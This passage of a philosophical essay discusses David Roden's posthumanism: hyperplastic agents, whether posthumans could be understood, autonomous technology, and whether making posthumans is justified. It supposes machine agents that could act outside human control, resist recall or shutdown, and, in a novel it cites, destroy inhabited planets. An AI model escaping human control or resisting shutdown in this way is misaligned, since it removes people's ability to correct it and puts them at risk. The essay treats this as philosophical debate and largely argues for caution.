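4. It therefore cannot use the concepts of belief and desire to plan its changes or to predict what it will do.

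A hyperplastic agent, unlike a human, cannot assume that it will keep a belief until it finds evidence against it, because its next adjustment to itself might delete the belief whatever the evidence. It would have to understand itself in other terms. Other hyperplastic agents would have the same difficulty predicting it, and so would we, since we make sense of others by attributing beliefs and desires to them.

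This argument depends on the premise that we cannot infer mental facts from physical ones. If we could, a hyperplastic agent could work out in advance how each adjustment would change its beliefs, and the concepts of belief and desire would be excellent planning tools. Roden acknowledges that he is assuming Davidson's view is right, or at least repairable. The argument is therefore most effective against people who already think the mind is irreducible, including Davidson himself, and philosophers who think psychology reduces to physics can ignore it.

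Even if we grant the premise, Roden's own illustration conflicts with step 2. He imagines a hyperplastic agent that dislikes the memories it associates with the taste of milk, so it finds the relevant pathways and disconnects them. To do this, it must know which pathways carry which memories and what cutting them will do, but according to step 2 it can't reliably know the result. Also, an agent that can change itself need not do so constantly. If it left most of its structure alone for a century, its neighbours might come to understand it in the ordinary way.

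Roden conceded in 2018 that hyperplasticity is an "ideal limit" and that significant degrees of it may be impossible in worlds like ours. He called the example "salutary not demonstrative". An imaginary agent could still refute the claim that every *possible* agent must have beliefs and desires, but only if it really is an agent, which the bounded side denies. Roden acknowledges that if agency consists in taking part in shared practices, a hyperplastic agent is a contradiction in terms, although he adds that almost any agency in animals would be too. The thought experiment therefore cannot refute Brandom without the interpreter argument. We can also infer little from it about posthumans that could actually exist unless we know how close anything could come to the limit, and whether beliefs and desires would gradually become less useful as it did.

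### Radical aliens

Roden was more optimistic about understanding posthumans in the 2012 essay. There he defined a radical alien as a being that humans could never understand, even under ideal conditions, and argued that we have no grounds for thinking posthumans would be radical aliens. If humans were *necessarily* unable to understand something, that inability would be part of a human essence, and he rejects such essences. He accepted that unaltered humans might fail to understand posthumans, but thought technology might produce go-betweens who could think in both human and posthuman ways. "Posthuman Studies" could then become a real field of research.

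After the book came out, Roden wrote that there might be radical aliens among the possible posthumans, and in the 2015 paper he calls hyperplastic agents "radically uninterpretable". He concludes there that we could not understand such agents without abandoning the concepts we now use to understand ourselves. This leaves open whether altered humans with other concepts might understand them, as he allowed in the 2012 essay. But his emphasis did change, from the hope of building go-betweens to the possibility that anyone who understood such a being would have stopped thinking in terms of persons.

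The 2012 argument was too quick in any case, because rejecting essences doesn't show that human understanding has no limits. Dogs will never understand calculus, and the limits of their brains explain why without any appeal to a canine essence.

### Unbinding taken to the end

In the book, Roden replaces the bounded side's demanding idea of agency with functional autonomy. In 2018 he decided that even this assumed too much, because a self-maintaining system needs something to maintain, such as a boundary or a body temperature. A hyperplastic agent only has to keep its hyperplasticity, so we might not recognise it as an agent.

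Roden saw two possible responses and found neither satisfactory. We could accept that there may be agents we cannot recognise, but then our criteria for agency don't cover all agents. Or we could insist that agents must be recognisable, but then "agent" means little more than whatever we call an agent under our present practices, which doesn't help us think about a future that may not include us. He concluded that the disconnection thesis no longer has a principled way to identify disconnections when they occur. He even suspected that the idea of the Wide Human was another way of privileging ourselves. In *Against Non-Philosophical Humanism*, also from 2018, Roden says that we no longer have any model of thought, meaning or subjectivity for setting limits on the posthuman.

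Without a criterion of agency, Roden can no longer exclude discarded phones by restricting disconnection to agents, and the claim that there could be "powerful nonhuman agents" becomes very hard to assess.

The argument does not force Roden to accept this consequence either, because a test that would miss some hypothetical agents can still identify others. If a colony of machines repaired itself, found its own energy and no longer needed people, its functional autonomy would be good reason to say that it had disconnected, whatever we thought about hyperplastic agents. By 2020 Roden accepted that it is hard to conceive of agency without a fairly stable body that maintains itself, but he still refused to treat this or any other feature of our bodies as a limit on what posthumans could be.

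## If posthumans cannot be predicted, what should we do about them?

If Roden is right, nobody can describe posthumans in advance, so we cannot use a description of them to decide whether to make them. In chapter 7, he argues that we also have much less control over technology than we would need to develop what looks safe and stop what doesn't. He calls his theory the new substantivism.

### A process that nobody controls

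Instrumentalists hold that tools are neutral, so we can judge only the ends people use them for. A kitchen knife, for example, can slice bread or kill someone. Substantivists reply that modern technology displaces other values, whatever people meant to use it for. In *In and Out of Control*, a paper on the same subject, Roden discusses two substantivists, Martin Heidegger and the French sociologist and theologian Jacques Ellul.

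Heidegger called the essence of modern technology "enframing". According to e-flux's *For a Planetary Thinking*, this means regarding everything that exists as a calculable resource. A hydroelectric dam, for example, produces power but also leads people to see the river as a stock of energy.

According to *The Technological System*, Ellul used "technique" to mean all the methods people use to achieve maximum efficiency, in factories and bureaucracies but also in counselling, sport and parenting. Vaccari (2020), in *Neosubstantivism as Cosmotechnics*, explains that Ellul saw these methods as reinforcing one another until they form a system that develops by its own laws. So Ellul thought it futile to try to suppress the bad side of technique and keep the good. The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* recounts that he sent a conference on technology an essay doubting that rational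 control was still possible.

Roden divides Ellul's theory into two parts. The first defines technique as essentially the pursuit of efficiency, and the second explains how technique escapes human control. Roden rejects the first part and keeps a version of the second.

Roden keeps the idea of self-augmentation. The book defines this, in a passage Raus quotes, as the tendency of each technique to multiply the growth of others, whether in neighbouring fields or in quite separate ones. Punched cards, for example, controlled the patterns on Jacquard looms in the early nineteenth century. Charles Babbage borrowed them for his design of a calculating engine, and by the middle of the twentieth century programmers were feeding them to computers. Nobody intended the whole sequence, though each person involved had a purpose.

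The example also helps to explain why Roden drops the appeal to efficiency. Techniques can multiply one another only if people can copy them into new contexts, where they may do different jobs. Efficiency depends on the job, and a card that is efficient for weaving a flower is not necessarily efficient for calculating a table of logarithms, so no single standard of efficiency applies to the card in every use. Roden argues in *In and Out of Control* that the two parts of Ellul's theory are incompatible because his account of autonomy requires that techniques can be copied across contexts, and his account of their essence does not allow this.

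Roden models this replication on Derrida's account of language. Derrida argued that a word must be repeatable in situations its first users never thought of, so no fixed set of rules can settle its use. Techniques are similar, though they also depend on particular ways of copying them, such as manuals or standard parts. It follows that technology has no built-in purpose and, contrary to Ellul's view, doesn't impose one set of values. In a 2018 paper that cites this chapter of the book, Roden says that planetary technology is not even a monster ruled by efficiency and that its growth is "contrary to any end".

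Vaccari distrusts all talk of autonomous technology, because treating technology as an agent hides the people and companies who direct it. The main target is Kurzweil, who presents accelerating technology as a natural process when, in Vaccari's view, a few powerful people manage it. This criticism applies less to Roden, who doesn't think technology wants anything. But even if nobody controls technology as a whole, some people may have much more influence over it than others, and anyone who wanted to change its direction would need to know who they are.

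### Why we would find out late

In his 2012 essay, Roden also says he thinks any disconnection would probably be *diachronically emergent*, a term he takes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A property is diachronically emergent if it appears over time and nobody could have inferred it from the starting state of the process. We can discover it only by letting the process run.

Roden starts from a minimal definition of posthumans. Many technologies might produce a being that can act outside the human system, and they may share nothing except that they work and could cause disconnection. We therefore can't learn what posthumans would be like by analysing the idea of disconnection. Nor can we learn much from imaginary technologies, since only a prototype would show which of them are feasible. By the time somebody built one, a disconnection might already be beginning.

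Roden compares our position with that of forecasters in the nineteenth century. The mathematician George Boole and the logician Gottlob Frege developed formal languages for logic, and the syntax of modern programming languages is built on that work. At the time, the work seemed extremely abstract. There was no computer industry, or anything like one, for forecasters to draw conclusions from, so nobody could have predicted its effect on the world.

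This is a good example of a technique whose importance was invisible when it was new, but it doesn't show that the effects stayed invisible until they happened. Working computers existed by 1950, and an informed person could then have made reasonable guesses about their effects that Frege could not have made in 1880. We might likewise learn about posthumans in stages, with plenty of warning before anything left the human system. Roden needs the stronger claim that the *morally* important features would not be apparent until disconnection was under way. He calls this plausible, and it may be, but the history of logic can't establish it.

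Humphreys also points out that a property is diachronically emergent only once, because after we have seen a process produce it, we can predict that similar processes will do so again. This is encouraging, but it helps us only with processes that are similar enough. If engineers made an uploaded mind that became independent of us, we would learn something about uploaded minds but perhaps very little about a swarm of machines with no central self.

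### The posthuman impasse

These claims make it hard to say how we should act. Roden describes two policies in the 2012 essay. We could *account* for posthumans by assessing the ethics of helping to create them, or *discount* them and consider only how our technology will affect humans and modestly enhanced humans.

Accounting for posthumans may be impossible. Liberals such as John Rawls value the capacity to form and pursue a conception of a good life. A being whose experience had no self at its centre might be unable to regard itself as having a life, so Rawls's standard would give us no way to assess its existence. Kantian standards are no more promising. But discounting posthumans seems irresponsible, because they would result from our actions and the stakes could be enormous. Roden calls this bind the posthuman impasse, and in his 2011 abstract he called it "the paradox of accounting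 and discounting".

Roden takes his hard case from Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which a system called Economics 2.0 replaces human markets. It matches supply with demand too quickly for anyone who has to think through a continuous personal consciousness, so software agents without a first-person point of view take over. These agents pulverise inhabited planets and convert them to more "productive" uses. Even the enhanced descendants of humans become redundant.

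Stross presents this as dreadful and rather funny. Roden remarks that a novelist can decide the moral character of an invented future, but that we couldn't do so if we met real posthumans. He says we can't assume that a world with posthumans and no humans would be worse than one with humans and no posthumans. If posthumans differed from us as much as we differ from other primates, we might be unable to judge their lives fairly.

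That is reasonable as a point about the value of posthuman lives, but Economics 2.0 also kills people who want to go on living. We don't need to understand the software agents to know that this is terrible for the victims. Something of great value might exist afterwards, and we might be unable to compare it with the loss, but we understand the loss well enough to do part of the evaluation now.

### The argument for making posthumans

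Roden thinks we can escape the impasse. His argument in the 2012 essay goes roughly like this:

1. Our technical activity might contribute to the creation of posthumans, with very good or very bad results.
2. We have a duty, other things being equal, to evaluate what our activity may bring about, so we should not discount posthumans.
3. The morally important features of posthumans would be diachronically emergent, so we can't evaluate them before any exist.
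4. Once some exist, we may be in a better position to evaluate them.
5. If we have an interest in evaluating something, we have an interest in bringing about the conditions for doing so.
6. We therefore have an interest in making posthumans, or in becoming posthuman where that would help us to understand them.

According to Raus, the book concludes that the only way to know whether posthumanity is desirable is to create posthumans. Raus quotes Roden's suggestion that what looks to us like a moral danger might let us explore "morally considerable states of being" that we don't yet know about.

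Under step 2, we have to evaluate posthumans only because we might help to make them. If we could reliably avoid making them, we could satisfy the duty by refraining, just as people who decide not to have children don't need to work out how to raise them. The argument therefore depends on the new substantivist claim that nobody can foresee where techniques will spread. If that is true, nobody can be sure of avoiding making posthumans, so we can't rely on refraining to satisfy the duty.

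Step 4 became harder to defend once Roden allowed, after 2012, that there might be posthumans we could never understand. If we made one, we would learn little about whether its life was worth living. Someone who became one might find out, but might not be able to tell us.

### The precautionary objection

Roden considers the objection that disconnection is too dangerous to try. The precautionary principle puts a heavier burden of proof on those who defend a possibly harmful activity than on those who oppose it. So people who want to make posthumans would first have to show that things will not go badly wrong, and by step 3 they can't. The principle would then make it wrong to evaluate posthumans in the way Roden proposes.

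Roden replies by distinguishing two versions of the principle, drawing on Buchanan's criticism of it:

- A *strict* version forbids any technology whose long-range effects are at all uncertain. This would forbid almost every technical decision, including a decision to give a technology up. We depend so heavily on technical systems that abandoning them could be as disastrous as any alternative.
- A *moderate* version asks for reasonable evidence of possible harm before we act against a technology. But if disconnection is diachronically emergent, this evidence won't be available until the technology is close to producing it.

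Roden concludes that even a cautious person must get into a position where they can identify the danger. Trying to make posthumans is therefore compatible with reasonable precaution.

His objection to the strict version is good, but it doesn't apply equally to every decision to hold back. People would starve if we gave up farm machinery, but we would go on much as before if we declined to build a machine that could maintain itself without us. A principle could also be strict only about harms that are both catastrophic and irreversible, which would allow ordinary technology but still cover something like Economics 2.0.

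The reply to the moderate version has a gap. By Roden's account, we get the evidence when technology is *poised* for disconnection, before disconnection happens. A cautious person could support research up to that point and then stop. We would not yet know whether the resulting posthumans would be good or bad, but knowing that we were about to find out may be enough reason to pause.

Raus doubts that we could stop in time. Precaution requires some control over the process, and he takes Roden to have shown that we will probably identify the dangerous technologies too late. We might recognize the change only after it has happened. The only sure alternative is to stop technological progress altogether, which Raus thinks is unrealistic and probably undesirable.

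Late warnings can still be useful, however. Manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons around 1930 as safe refrigerants. Chemists warned in 1974 that they could damage the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to limit them. Nobody had foreseen the problem, but governments could still act because the chemicals did not resist. Posthumans might resist, and since they would by definition be able to act outside the human system, we might be unable to recall them or switch them off. This makes Raus's worry about late warnings more serious, but it is also a reason against learning about posthumans by making them.

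### Does wanting to know justify the risk?

Roden concludes that we have an interest in making posthumans, but an interest can be outweighed. I have an interest in knowing whether a wild mushroom is poisonous, but this gives me very little reason to eat it. Knowledge helps us make a decision only if we get it while the decision is still open, and if making posthumans were irreversible, we would learn whether it was a good idea too late.

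Ignorance by itself doesn't favour making posthumans either. Suppose we have no idea whether their lives would be wonderful or dreadful. The possible benefits are a reason to make them and the possible harms are a reason not to, but if we can't compare the two, we can't say which reason is stronger. We do know that people who already exist could lose everything, and that favours caution.

Roden could best reply that disconnection may be gradual and partial, with some altered people still able to talk to ordinary humans. We could learn something from small changes of this kind while we could still reverse them. The argument would then support careful, reversible experiments in altering ourselves, but not releasing independent agents whose behaviour we couldn't predict.

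The two halves of the book's case are also in tension. If nobody controls technology, it is unclear how we could act on an interest in making posthumans, but if some of us can make them on purpose, we presumably have some power to refrain as well. Roden needs a middle position in which individuals and groups can influence what happens near them, although nobody directs technology as a whole.

As Nemura describes it, Roden's final chapter poses a problem rather than prescribing a course of action. The problem is how we can remain functionally autonomous, able to maintain ourselves and form useful connections, when technology may overturn the conditions in which we make our choices. Roden answers that we should look for technical changes that would preserve or extend this capacity and avoid those that would reduce it. Adaptability is valuable for anyone living in a system that nobody controls,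 though it is not good in itself. Humans who encountered posthumans might also change unpredictably, and would then be responsible for choosing new values.

Roden can apply this account to Economics 2.0. In his 2018 paper, he explains that we experience a drastic loss of functional autonomy as harm, as when arthritis makes it painful to move. People whom the system made redundant, or whose planets it destroyed, would have good reason to resist it. But the software agents might gain autonomy from the same events, and the account includes no method for weighing their gain against our loss.

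Nemura thinks this ethics is descriptive and that we still have to choose whether to adopt it, but considers it an indispensable starting point. Part of its support comes from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who explained morality as a device that people with limited sympathies invented to prevent endless and dangerous conflict. Mackie's account is less reassuring when applied to posthumans. People accept restraints partly because they need one another, and a posthuman is a being that no longer needs us.

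### Risk, suffering and democracy

Searle objects that the book offers no guidance on existential risks, which could destroy any posthuman future as well as the human one. He also thinks Roden infers from the lack of a human essence that we should be free to create whatever posthumans we like. He compares this to a parent refusing to learn from a difficult youth. He argues that humanity has made moral progress and should use what it has learned, particularly to ensure that any posthumans we make suffer less than we do.

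Roden doesn't draw that inference. In the 2012 essay he says that some outcomes could mean rapid extinction "or something even worse", and that we have a duty to try to avoid the bad ones. But the only method he offers is to get close enough to identify them, so Searle's complaint about guidance stands. On suffering, Roden could reply that we may be unable to tell whether a very strange being suffers. That difficulty is real, but it seems a better reason not to make such beings than to make them.

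Searle also worries about where posthumans would come from. Military and corporate competition gets the most resources, so he fears that the strangest results will emerge there and be terrifying. He doesn't need to predict what any posthuman would be like to have this worry, because we know roughly where the money goes. Governments can set conditions on how people spend it.

He therefore wants stricter, democratically established ethical limits on technology, and can't see how to reconcile them with Roden's wish to keep unfamiliar paths open. Roden went further in 2018, arguing that there can be no "state politics" of disconnection. We would have to settle who gets a say before deciding, but becoming posthuman would change who "we" are. Only those who had changed would know what we were choosing, so any real deliberation would already have begun the change we were deliberating about.

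This shows that no vote could be final or fully informed, but not that a vote would be illegitimate. In 1918 a British parliament that only men had elected gave many women the vote, and so changed the electorate that would judge the decision. Roden could answer that those men and women already shared a language and most of their moral ideas, whereas humans and posthumans might not. But the people deciding whether to allow the first disconnection would all be human, and they could reasonably refuse.
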